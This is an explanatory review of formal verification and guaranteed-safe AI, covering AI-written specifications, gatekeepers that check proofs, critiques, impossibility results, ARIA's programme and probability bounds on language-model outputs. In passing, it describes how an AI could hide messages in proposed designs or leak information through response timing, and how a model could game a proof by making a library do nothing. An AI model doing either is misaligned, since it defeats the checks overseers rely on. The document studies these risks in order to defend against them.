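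Partial specifications also let engineers start small. Lahiri describes a range from single test cases, through conditions that a program checks as it runs, to contracts that a verifier proves for all inputs. Workshop slides from the Iris Project (2026) recommend testing partial specifications while writing them, so that assurance grows gradually and mistakes show up early. However, a partial specification always leaves something out. A program free of memory errors can still pay the wrong person, so an honest description of the guarantee includes the class of failure that the proof rules out.

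### Specifications written by AI

Lahiri's term *intent formalization* means using AI to translate what a user informally wants into specifications that a program can check. One system, TiCoder, has a language model write several candidate programs and looks for inputs for which they give different outputs. It then shows the user a possible output and asks whether it is right. For "find the shared elements from two lists", it might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user says no, TiCoder discards every candidate that keeps repeats. In a study of 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code they judged correctly rose from 40 to 84 per cent. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but the method has a clear advantage because most people find it easier to judge an example than a formula.

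AI and automated checks can also find gaps that experts miss. Lahiri describes a specification from GPT-4 for the same task, which expert reviewers had labelled "strong". It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, but it didn't require the result to include every shared element, so an empty list always satisfied it. An automated check revealed that the specification was incomplete by altering correct outputs and testing whether it rejected them.

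Without such checks, a high success rate may mean little. Vempaty and colleagues reproduced an existing method for generating verified code, using Claude Opus 4.7 on 164 simple programming tasks. The verifier accepted 99.1 per cent of the programs, but 94.7 per cent of those had no postcondition, the part of a specification that constrains the output. The method did not call for one. Instead, it put the expected results in test statements, which the verifier assumed to be true and the program checked only when it ran. The mistake was to report the verifier's acceptance rate as a measure of correctness.

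Misu and colleagues found that 22.7 per cent of about 15,000 verified Java specifications had no postcondition (a condition on outputs). Coding agents, including Codex and Claude Code, wrote better specifications when the researchers gave them separate scores for the conditions on inputs and on outputs.

Subtler faults seem to be more common in specifications than emptiness. Wang and colleagues examined 7,081 specifications that a verifier had accepted and found only 104 that were provably empty, but only 42.3 per cent passed all their checks, which also tested examples and compared each specification with a reference version. This probably overstates the problem, because more than half of the flagged specifications had failed only an attempted proof of equivalence, and such a failure doesn't establish that anything is wrong. The models, which included GPT-4o, were also old by late 2026.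 The reference versions had faults too. Wang and colleagues picked out 61 suspicious ones from 762 and judged 36 to be probably defective. After one of these was repaired, 10 of the 11 specifications that had failed against it matched it.

Models can write worse specifications when they are shown the code. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) found that models given incorrect programs were misled by the faulty code more often than they wrote specifications that were merely too weak. If a program meant to return the largest number returns the smallest, a model may write a specification that requires the smallest, and the proof will succeed. Writing the specification before the code, from the requirements alone, avoids this particular problem.

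Automatic checks can't fully replace a human reader, because a program can compare two formulas but can't compare a formula with an intention that exists only in someone's head. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) concludes that the user must do the checking, and proposes a specification language close enough to English for a non-programmer to read.

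In *AutoAssumption*, Sadalski, Guo and colleagues (2026) used AI models to turn 89 published machine-learning algorithms into proofs for Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step of a formal proof. They write that Lean checks each proof against the problem statement, "not the statement against the field". A person has to confirm that the statement captures what researchers in the field mean. For one family of algorithms, which speed up a language model, the statement can require that the output probabilities stay exactly the same, but not that the answers be good, because nobody has a mathematical definition of a good answer.

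Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs, and ARIA is funding tools that help people audit them by pointing out edge cases and hidden assumptions. Examples help but don't guarantee that a specification is right. Vempaty and colleagues also built a system in which every program had to satisfy a separate specification and pass the examples in the task description. On two sets of problems, 11 and 15 per cent of the verified programs still failed tests that the system had not seen.

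The reader also needs to know the subject the rule covers. Someone fluent in Lean could check every symbol of the braking rule and overlook the wrong unit. A brake engineer who read the same rule in plain words would know at once that the car could never reach its threshold of 60 metres per second.

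## Guarantees about effects in the world

A rule that a car must brake for an obstacle concerns speeds and distances, so proving that a car obeys it requires a mathematical description of how the car moves. Dalrymple and colleagues proposed Guaranteed Safe AI, an approach in which every guarantee includes such a description. The colleagues include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark. These three and Dalrymple discovered at an international summit at Bletchley Park how similar their separate plans for safe AI were.

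### World model, specification and verifier

The approach uses three components alongside the AI system. The *world model* describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* checks whether the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is correct. Engineers need the world model to prove things about outcomes, such as whether aircraft collide. Without it, a proof can only relate the system's inputs to its outputs, as the ACAS Xu proofs did for the advice the networks gave.

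In an appendix, Dalrymple and colleagues define each part as a function:

- The AI system is a policy π, which chooses each action, possibly at random, on the basis of everything it has observed and done so far.
- The world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next.
- The specification ψ assigns a number from 0 to 1 to each pair of policy and world model. The number might be the probability of a disaster.
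- The verifier V computes or estimates that number.

The system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range. If society accepts a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the condition is

V(π, m) ⊆ [0, 0.000001]

The world model returns a set of distributions because some uncertainties have no known odds. It might put the chance of a brake failure at one in 100,000 but assign no probabilities to what another driver will do. The verifier then has to show that the specification holds whatever that driver does.

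A Guaranteed Safe AI system also has to meet three criteria:

1. The specification reflects how much risk society accepts, ideally after public deliberation.
2. The verifier gives a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model.
3. The world model covers every potential future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, allows for more than can really happen.

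No verifier can check the last criterion, because a verifier works only with what the model contains. People have to judge whether the model leaves anything out.

These guarantees do not require understanding how the AI system works. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed that even an inscrutable AI should have to supply a safety proof with each action it recommends. A small, trusted program called a *gatekeeper* checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann stresses that the approach does not try to prove anything about the weights of large AI models. This avoids the network-size limits of neural-network verifiers, but the guarantee then depends heavily on the world model.

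### When an estimate only converges

Dalrymple and colleagues accept three forms of guarantee: a proof that the system meets the specification for all inputs, a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and an estimate of such a bound that converges to the right value with more computing time.

A converging estimate is a doubtful guarantee. Suppose a system fails in one simulated scenario in a million, and the verifier estimates the failure rate by running scenarios at random. The estimate is certain to converge to the true rate as more scenarios are run. But after 100,000 scenarios there is a 90 per cent chance that the verifier has seen no failures and puts the rate at zero. Running more scenarios would correct the estimate, but engineers cannot tell from the proof of convergence how many they need.

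Ammann calls this kind of proof weaker for much the same reason, since an estimate can miss a whole class of outcomes. The 2024 paper ranks verifiers from level 0 to level 10. It puts convergence alone at levels 6 and 7 and sets level 8 as the minimum for strong guarantees. Level 8 adds a formula for how much of the space of possibilities the verifier has covered after a finite time. For random samples, the rule of three gives a similar kind of bound. If 100,000 runs produce no failures, it supports a failure rate of at most 3 in 100,000 with 95 per cent confidence.

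The formal definition allows a verifier that never stops and keeps producing new ranges for the answer. As printed, it requires each range to contain the earlier ones, so the answers could only get vaguer. The intended requirement is presumably the reverse, that each range lies inside the one before. If the ranges also close in on the true value, then every range contains it, and the verifier gives sound bounds at every stage. If an estimate converges without such bounds, someone deciding whether to deploy the system doesn't know how certain the estimate is.

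### A tank in a storm

A small example shows how the parts fit together. Water flows into a 100-litre tank at up to 5 litres a minute. At the start of each minute, a controller reads the level. If it is 90 litres or more, the controller opens an outlet that drains 8 litres a minute, and otherwise it keeps the outlet shut. The world model is

next level = level + inflow − outflow, with inflow anywhere from 0 to 5

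The specification is that the level stays below 95, and the tank starts below 95. The proof is by induction. Suppose the level L is below 95 at the start of some minute.

- If L is below 90, the outlet is shut, and the level ends the minute at no more than L + 5, which is below 95.
- If L is 90 or more, the outlet is open, and the level ends the minute at no more than L + 5 − 8 = L − 3, which is below 92.

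Either way, the next minute also starts below 95 litres, and so does every minute after it. The level also stays below 95 during each minute, because it rises by at most 5 litres when the outlet is shut and falls when the outlet is open.

Now a storm brings in 12 litres a minute. If the level is 89 litres when the minute starts, the outlet stays shut and the water reaches the 100-litre brim before the minute is over. Even with the outlet open, the level would rise by 4 litres a minute. The proof is still correct, but it establishes that the level stays below 95 litres only if the inflow never exceeds 5 litres a minute.

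If the engineers had allowed for 12 litres a minute in the world model, the verifier would have found this counterexample before the storm happened. They could then have fitted an outlet that drains 15 litres a minute and opens at 85. The same induction shows that this tank stays below 97. The tank needs a larger outlet and holds less water, but the model only has to set an upper limit on the rain, not forecast it. The guarantee still depends on somebody's judgement that the worst storm will bring no more than 12 litres a minute.

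Another option is to put a probability on the assumption. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a property proved in the model holds in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If the chance ε of a storm starting in any given minute is at most one in a million, the original tank has at least a 99.86 per cent chance of staying safe for a day, but only at least a 59 per cent chance for a year. ε has to come from rainfall records, so it has all the weaknesses of statistical evidence.

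Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend monitoring the assumptions and having a trustworthy backup. A gauge on the inlet could open the outlet as soon as the inflow passed 5 litres a minute. If the level was 90 at that point, the backup system would have two and a half minutes to close a valve upstream.

### Why advanced AI might need such guarantees

The case for applying this method to advanced AI starts with how dangerous it could be. Aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices have to pass rigorous certification. Dalrymple and colleagues think it plausible that some AI systems will soon be at least as dangerous, and conclude that they should meet standards at least as strict. People disagree about how close such systems are, but few would argue that more dangerous systems should meet lower standards. Dalrymple and colleagues also put the burden of proof on developers once a system passes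 some threshold of risk or capability.

That does not mean the standard has to be a mathematical proof. In the paper's own comparison, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a deeper theory of engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. Bridge engineers achieved this with mathematical models, generous safety margins and inspections. Their success is evidence for using models, but weaker evidence that proofs are needed.

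The argument for proofs is that tests cannot show that a very rare failure is rare enough, and that an intelligent opponent makes matters worse. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) argued that trying to prevent harm is not enough against a superintelligent adversary, or a person using a superintelligent system. He wants harms such as a designed pandemic to be impossible under the laws of physics. A proof rules out every attack covered by the model it is based on, including attacks no tester would think of, so a capable attacker will look for one outside that model. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have already broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro propose verifying the hardware as well, building up from simple sensors and chips with proofs based on physics.

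The need for a world model is easier to defend. Nobody can prove that a tank will not overflow without assuming something about the inflow. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that any other approach to safety also rests on assumptions about the world. A world model at least lets regulators and the public see those assumptions and challenge them.

The weakest step is the claim that good enough world models are possible. Dalrymple and colleagues reason that an AI system can threaten humanity only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if such planning is possible, so are sufficiently accurate models of the world. But a guarantee has to rule out every harmful plan, which may require a more complete model than finding one plan that works.

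Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that provably safe systems are the only path that guarantees safe, controlled artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do). If "guarantees" means "proves", this is close to true by definition. The open question is whether a mix of other methods could make the risk low enough without a proof. Dalrymple and colleagues more cautiously recommend funding cheap tests and ambitious proofs side by side. They allow that researchers might get guarantees another way, such as by extracting a readable program from a network and proving properties of that program.

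### Physics, biology and people

In 2024, Andrew Dickson published the most detailed critique of the programme. Dickson mainly argues that guarantees will "at best pertain only to severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world, a passage Ammann quotes in the reply. One of Dickson's examples is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers verified that its software was free of certain bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing, or even about what would happen if a transistor failed.

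Ammann accepts that the guarantees concern a model, and replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. If a model has the temperature staying below 50 degrees, and it always does, then a proof that relies on that limit is sound. This also answers much of Dickson's objection that nobody can measure the starting state of the world in enough detail, since the proof about the tank required only that the level start below 95. But each limit still has to be true, and Ammann's example of a successful model does not show how to establish that. In the example, Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulator that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The robot could beat most people, but as Ammann concedes, nobody had certified how far the simulated bat might differ from a real one.

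Omohundro replied to Dickson that physicists already have a complete theory of everyday phenomena, and that each branch of engineering has tested models and design rules based on it. Chip designers follow rules that give strong assurance that a chip will work as intended. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who thought that a proof based on today's physics might lose its relevance when physicists revise their theories. That seems a minor problem, since a specification can require a system to stay within conditions where current theories are known to be accurate. A larger problem is that engineers rarely derive a working model from fundamental theory. They measure how a pump behaves, for example, and fit a curve to the results, so even a model in a mature field rests partly on tests.

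Biological effects are harder to guarantee. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make dangerous sequences. Dickson objected that predicting what a new virus does to a person would take a physical simulation of the whole body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

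Ammann and Omohundro each answer by choosing an easier property. Ammann suggests proving that a virus cannot get into human cells. A program would pair each protein that the virus codes for with each protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether the two could let the virus in. The model would need to cover only a patch of membrane 100 nanometres in radius. The check would reject some useful gene therapies, which Ammann accepts for the sake of caution. It would not cover toxins or viruses that attack crops, which would need their own rules.

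Omohundro would have a biosafety board approve a list of sequences, and would then prove only that the machine makes nothing else. The proof would then cover the behavior of one machine and not the biology, which is much easier to prove things about. However, somebody could join permitted fragments together afterwards. Ammann tries to cover this by checking every sequence that a person could make from them with ordinary laboratory work.

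Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people by listing what a person might do, without assigning probabilities, so that the verifier has to cover every possibility. This is sound, but if the list is long enough, few useful properties will hold. Ammann says that the approach does not suit chatbots, because natural language is too open to specify, or problems that depend on what particular individuals do. Ammann sees better prospects in electricity grids, supply chains and other areas that are scientifically well understood.

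A powerful AI could still try to influence people through the solutions it proposes, for example by hiding a message in a design. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is both correct and unique. The AI can then only give that solution or decline, so each use conveys at most one bit of information. A request for the prime factors of a number in ascending order has only one correct answer, but a request for a bridge has many. A looser rule could allow a limited number of solutions. Picking one of 1,024 acceptable designs, for example, conveys at most 10 bits. Even with such limits, the AI might send information through how long it takes to answer.

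Dickson also expected any guarantees to cover only short periods. Ammann describes a design in which short periods are enough. An advanced controller may take any action that keeps the system *recoverable*, meaning that a simple, trusted backup could still keep it safe. For the tank, any level below 95 litres is recoverable if the inflow stays within 5 litres a minute. At 92 litres, leaving the outlet shut for a minute could raise the level to 97, so the backup takes over and opens it. The verifier checks only a step or two ahead, but repeating the check protects the tank for as long as the inflow stays within the limit.

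Critics and supporters disagree partly because they have different claims in mind. Dickson took supporters to be promising a failure rate of zero. Agustin Martinez Suñe replied that specifications in the 2024 paper can include probabilities of harm. That is true of the paper, but Dickson's reading fits Tegmark's talk, in which he demanded that harm be physically impossible.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another critic, attended the workshop where the 2024 paper was drafted. Hatfield-Dodds complains that supporters talk about closed, well-understood problems when arguing that guarantees are feasible, but about advanced AI in general when arguing that they are necessary. Ammann's proposal partly answers this complaint, because it would confine a dangerous AI and use it only on problems where a gatekeeper can check the answers. Nobody knows how much of the work people want from AI would fit within those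 limits, and a developer who ignored them would have a more useful product.

Hatfield-Dodds also argues that monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. This argument is less convincing, because every guarantee of this kind depends on assumptions, and a monitor checks some of them.

The last main dispute is about how much AI can help. Dickson agreed that AI would get better at proofs but saw little sign that it would help with models and specifications, where most of the difficulty lies. Progress on proofs has been fast. In a second talk titled *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) reported that success rates for automatic verification had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in a year. Ammann reported an earlier rise from 26 to 63 per cent in a year on miniF2F, a benchmark for automated theorem proving. Ammann also expects AI to help people write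 world models by suggesting parts and looking for gaps, much as it helps programmers. That is plausible, but errors in a model of a storm can be found only by observation, not with a proof checker.

### Impossibility theorems

A different kind of objection is that no amount of effort could make AI provably safe. The best-known theorem cited for this is Rice's theorem, from 1953. It establishes that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

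For any program M, we can write a controller that runs M and then opens a valve. The controller opens the valve only if M finishes, so a verifier that could always tell whether a controller ever opens the valve could also tell whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

Rice's theorem rules out a verifier that is both sound and complete for all programs. A sound verifier can still prove properties of particular programs and return "unknown" for the rest. The theorem does not apply to neural networks that run through a fixed number of layers and stop, so complete verifiers for such networks can exist. Omohundro replies to objections of this kind that engineers do not need to verify arbitrary programs, because they can design programs to be verifiable. A gatekeeper applies the same idea by rejecting any proposal without a valid proof. The theorem then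 limits how many good proposals the gatekeeper can accept, without causing it to accept bad ones.

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, claims a stronger limit. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of digits, K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Hasan encodes an AI system's input, its output and the policy it should follow as one string x, and writes P(x) for "the output complies with the policy". The theorem is that, for any sound proof system and any large enough n, the system cannot prove a statement of the form

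P(x) and K(x) > n

for any x. If it could, a short program could search through all the proofs until it found one of these statements and then print the x in it. That program would need only a fixed length plus roughly log n digits to specify n, which for large n is less than n. So x would have a description shorter than n after all, which contradicts the statement.

Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant behaviour above some level of complexity, but this does not follow from the theorem. The theorem shows that it is hard to prove that a string is complex, as the mathematician Gregory Chaitin established in 1974, but a verifier only has to prove P(x). If the policy is that the output must begin with a 0, half of all outputs comply, including some very complex ones, and a verifier can certify any of them by reading one digit.

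Hasan recommends that each output carry its own proof. This is sensible and close to what a gatekeeper requires, but it would still be subject to the claimed limit, because Hasan already defines a verifier as a program that checks proofs in a fixed system.

The paper by Scrivens on AI systems that modify themselves has a title about the limits of verification, but its impossibility result concerns classifiers. Scrivens wants a gate that accepts an unlimited number of good changes while the chances of accepting a bad one add up to a finite total. If good and bad changes overlap in the features that the classifier measures, then at each step

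chance of accepting a good change ≤ C · (chance of accepting a bad change)^β

where C is a constant and β lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the chance of accepting a bad change falls as 1/n² at step n, and β is 0.75. The chance of accepting a good one then falls at least as fast as C/n^1.5. Those chances also add up to a finite total, so the system eventually stops improving.

As an exception, a classifier might satisfy both conditions when the risks shrink only just fast enough to have a finite total. A sound verifier never accepts a bad change, so the theorem does not apply to it. The result is therefore a reason to prefer proof, provided that somebody has already defined which changes are bad.

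*On Controllability of AI* also suggests, as an intuition and not a theorem, that proving anything significant about an extremely complex system is probably impossible. This worry is reasonable for proofs about a whole AI system, but it applies less to a gatekeeper, which checks one proposed action at a time. None of these results shows that useful guarantees are unachievable. The practical obstacles Dickson describes are a stronger reason for doubt.

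### How ARIA changed its plan

The largest practical trial of the idea came from the British research agency ARIA. According to Ammann, the original plan for its Safeguarded AI programme, published in early 2024, was to show that the most advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. That success would help build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

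One strand of the programme was to build tools for writing models and checking proofs, a second was to develop the AI needed to use those tools, and a third was to apply them. ARIA intended to award a single £18 million grant for the second strand, which covered machine learning, to a non-profit organisation with strong governance and security. It first funded up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals.

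In November 2025, ARIA announced that it had cancelled the machine-learning strand. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, said in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than expected. To Dalrymple, a dedicated team now seemed much less valuable, because AI companies would probably develop most of the necessary abilities anyway. Dalrymple had already thought it more likely than not that ARIA would choose none of the applicants.

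The agency's new thesis, which Ammann published as programme director in May 2026, moves the £18 million to the tools. It repeats the point about AI progress and adds a political reason, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity and moving on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. The programme still includes work on how the public should choose acceptable risks.

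ARIA's cancellation came before anyone had built the system it planned, so the programme has not yet shown whether gatekeepers work. The pace of AI progress is evidence that AI will make proofs easier to produce. It is much weaker evidence that AI can produce sound models of physical and social systems, which is what Dickson doubted.

The political reason weakens the original plan but does not affect the mathematics. A gatekeeper protects people only from the AI systems behind it, so one developer who does not use a gatekeeper can undo much of the benefit. Hardening infrastructure does not require every AI developer to agree, because the owner of a power grid can install a verified firewall independently.

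ARIA attributes the choice of cybersecurity to the growing threat from AI-assisted attacks and the faster feedback that software provides. Tegmark and Omohundro had also recommended starting with easier, well-specified problems, including cybersecurity, as Stephen Downes noted in a summary of their paper. Another advantage of software is that a firewall can reject any message it receives, whereas the tank cannot keep out rain. The firewall's designers can therefore aim to prove that it blocks forbidden traffic whatever an attacker sends. The proof would still assume that the hardware works as described, and it would cover only attacks that pass through the firewall.

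The programme runs until the end of 2027. Ammann counts it as a success in the narrow sense if it produces credible demonstrations on systems that matter. Ammann also lists several unsettled questions. One, which Dickson had also asked, is how to assure a regulator or customer that a proof applies to the machine in front of them. Others are how quickly the methods can spread from software to physical systems, and whether they will have advanced enough to justify a new round of funding for applications in 2027.

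## What can be proved about large language models and the software around them

The phrase "verified AI" can refer to a language model, to something the model has written, or to the software and hardware that run it. By late 2026, researchers had proved properties of all three. The results about models are the narrowest. Proofs about ordinary software have advanced quickly because language models now write the proofs.

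### Why text is harder than pixels

A language model works with *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps until it picks a special token that ends the response.

Text has no obvious equivalent of the region of similar images in a local robustness proof. Replacing "water" with "ammonia" in "Can I clean the bath with bleach and water?" changes only one word, but it changes the right answer because bleach and ammonia give off a toxic gas when mixed.

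Even harmless rewordings of a prompt are hard to cover. If the prompt has 100 tokens, the vocabulary has 50,000, and any three tokens may change, there are about 2 × 10¹⁹ prompts to check. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, so a verifier could draw a box around those numbers, as it does for pixels. But most points in the box would correspond to no text, and the bounds would get looser with every layer.

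Language models are also hard to verify because the same prompt can produce different responses. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) point out in *BEAVER* that existing verifiers assume a network has one fixed output for each input, so they cannot handle random choices that feed back into the next step. BEAVER therefore bounds the probability of a bad response to one prompt at a time.

### Bounds on what a model will write

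BEAVER comes from Gagandeep Singh's group at the University of Illinois. *VerifAI-2* (Lee, Shah and colleagues, 2026) lists the same four researchers on the programme of an April 2026 workshop at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. The group has since revised the paper.

The method needs a program that reads a complete response and decides whether it is acceptable. Let P be the total probability of all acceptable responses to a prompt. BEAVER explores possible responses and keeps two running totals:

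lower bound = probability of the responses found acceptable

upper bound = 1 − probability of the responses found unacceptable

Suppose a prompt asks for Ada's private email address, and a response is acceptable if it does not contain the address. The model's first token is "Sorry" with probability 0.7, the address with probability 0.2 (treating it as a single token) and something else with probability 0.1. BEAVER always follows up the likeliest unfinished text. After "Sorry", the model ends the response with probability 0.9, so the complete response "Sorry" has probability 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, and it is acceptable. After the address, the model also stops with probability 0.9, which gives an unacceptable response with probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. After three runs of the model,

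0.63 ≤ P ≤ 0.82

The other 0.19 belongs to responses that BEAVER has not yet examined. More runs would narrow the gap, but the bounds are sound at every stage. The method is branch-and-bound again, with unfinished responses in place of the on and off states of ReLUs.

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with 4 to 70 billion weights, all *open-weight*, meaning that anyone can download them. They gave each model 300 prompts for each of three tasks. In the privacy task, a response failed if it contained any of 3,294 addresses from the leaked emails of Enron, a bankrupt energy company. In the coding task, it failed if it matched a rule for spotting insecure C or C++ code. In the toxicity task, it failed if a separate classifier scored it as toxic. A prompt counted as "risky" if P was provably below 90 per cent, and as "safe" if P was provably at least 90 per cent.

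On toxicity, Llama-3.3-70B was risky on 279 prompts and safe on one, while the much smaller Qwen3-4B was risky on 54 and safe on 142. For comparison, the group drew complete responses at random and added up their exact probabilities. This method is just as sound, but it certified only 34 prompts as risky for Llama, partly because a repeated response adds no information. BEAVER took about two minutes per prompt.

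The group drew the prompts at random from a larger set that combines requests with instructions designed to get round a model's safeguards, so it could add a statistical guarantee about the whole set. With 95 per cent confidence, at least 42 per cent of the privacy prompts in the set, 27 per cent of the coding prompts and 14 per cent of the toxicity prompts are risky for each of the five models.

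The group also studied two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. When the code drafted in the reasoning passed the security rules, the answer was still certified risky in 22 per cent of cases for one model and 49 per cent for the other. A reviewer who read only the reasoning would have missed the problem in those risky answers.

Each of these bounds covers only a single prompt and a response of at most 32 tokens, or a sentence or two. A "safe" prompt can still produce a bad response one time in ten. Running BEAVER for longer would not help much with long responses. In two of the tasks, it stopped following any text with a probability below 0.001. If a model gives its first choice a 95 per cent probability at every step, even its most likely response falls below that limit after about 135 tokens.

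BEAVER is better at proving that a model is unsafe than that it is safe, because a single risky prompt disproves a claim about all prompts. In a talk abstract that Lummis (2026) posted in *GSAI Seminar May 2026*, Singh calls formal verification "a necessary foundation" for trustworthy AI at scale. The results support the smaller claim that developers can replace some sampling with exact bounds when responses are short. The abstract also mentions certificates for dangerous conversations. Wadhwa and colleagues class such work as statistical because it relies on samples.

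### Proofs from a model's internals

A proof could cover many inputs at once if someone understood how the model processes them. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), by Jason Gross and colleagues, tried this on very small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Each had one layer and had learned to pick the largest number in a list.

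Suppose each list has four numbers from 0 to 63. Running the model on all 16.8 million lists would prove exactly how often it is right. If researchers discover that the model gives most weight to the largest number and copies it to the output, they can instead check that each number gets more weight than every smaller one, which takes about 2,000 comparisons, and that the model copies each of the 64 numbers correctly. If the margins are wide enough that the rest of the list cannot change the result, this much shorter calculation covers every list.

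Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that a better understanding of a model leads to shorter proofs. They also found that a poor explanation gives a weak bound, so the bound can be used to judge the explanation. However, they could not do much to shorten the part of the proof about copying.

The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. A trained network contains many small deviations that no explanation accounts for, and a proof has to cover the worst case, in which they all push the answer in the same wrong direction. A hundred deviations of 0.01 each could add up to 1, but if their directions were random, the total would typically be about 0.1. Gross and colleagues suggest relaxing the worst-case assumption, but the result would be an estimate of typical behaviour rather than a proof.

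*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites two later studies that use the method and presents it as a way to compare explanations of how networks work. Comparing explanations is a more modest goal than certifying a language model, which has many layers and a task that is harder to state than picking the largest number.

### Proofs that a model writes

A language model can serve as the untrusted AI behind a gatekeeper. It supplies a proof with its work, and a small program checks the proof, so people do not have to trust the model.

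A plan for the 100-litre water tank shows how this works. Up to 5 litres a minute flow in, and the outlet drains 8 litres a minute when open. The tank now holds 78 litres, and an AI system proposes keeping the outlet shut for three minutes and then opening it for two. To prove that the level will stay below 95, it supplies an upper limit for the end of each minute:

83, 88, 93, 90, 87

The checker adds 5 to each limit, subtracts 8 if the outlet is open, and confirms that the result is no higher than the next limit. It also confirms that no limit reaches 95. If the system had written 92 instead of 93, the checker would have rejected the plan. An unreliable or malicious system can make the checker do needless work, but it cannot get an unsafe plan accepted if the checker works and the inflow stays within 5 litres a minute.

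Proofs about software are far longer, and proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq check them with a small core program called a *kernel*. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers writing such proofs one of the best uses of language models, because the checker rejects invalid proofs and the model has to try again. Mathematicians already rely on this arrangement. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help, in about 17 million lines of Lean. The proof was too long for anyone to read in full, but the organisation that develops Lean ran its checker and declared "full confidence" in it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

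The checker still has to be right. Lean has had bugs, but its kernel exists in several programming languages, and different versions are unlikely to share a bug. Another option is to prove the checker itself correct. *Keel* (2026) describes such a checker for BPF programs, which run inside the core of the Linux operating system, where a mistake can crash the whole machine. Each program comes with a certificate that it is safe to run. Keel's developers gave about 64 million altered certificates to Keel and to an earlier, unverified checker. Keel never crashed, hung or leaked memory, whereas the same kind of testing exposed at least five bugs in the earlier checker. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers also used AI to find new bugs in Linux's built-in verifier for BPF programs.

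Someone must also make sure that the model proves the right statement. Boris Cherny, who leads the coding tool Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 translate a software kit into formal languages, mainly Lean, which led to 16 sets of fixes. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) welcomes the fixes but argues that a run like this does not establish that the code is correct. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, but their point is sound, because if the AI misread the code while translating it, the proof applies to a different program from the one people run.

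In another Anthropic experiment, according to Help Net Security, Claude Mythos 5 looked for 21 known logic bugs by writing informal correctness proofs. It found eight when it had to work out the intended rule from the code, and all 21 when the researchers supplied the rule that each bug broke. Supplying that rule also gave the model a large hint about where to look.

### Turning tests into theorems

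One way to get a statement the model did not write is to take it from existing tests. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), a study with the verification company Theorem, does this for 123 open-source libraries. Jason Gross is a co-author.

The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for *fuzzing*, which means bombarding software with random inputs to make it crash. Each library has at least one *fuzz harness*, a short program that passes the random data to some of the library's functions. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe how the study turned harnesses into proofs:

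1. The team compiled a library and a harness into one program for RISC-V, an open processor standard, with added checks that turn memory errors into crashes.
2. Software combined this program with mathematical models of the processor and of Linux, and generated the statement that the program never crashes.
3. Claude wrote a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checked it.
4. If Claude found a real bug, it repaired the library and then proved the statement for the repaired version.

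A model could cheat at the last step by making the library do nothing, so that it never crashes. To discourage this, the team penalised repairs, gave credit for proving which inputs a repair affected, and audited every change.

The guarantee for each program is roughly this:

This compiled program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, with no memory error or failed assertion, assuming the models of the processor and of Linux are accurate. The proof is complete, and Rocq's kernel checked it.

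Claude proved such statements for 239 harnesses. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). By comparison, the seL4 kernel took about 20 person-years to verify. A typical proof has about 600,000 lines, but nobody needs to read them if the statement, the models and the checker are right.

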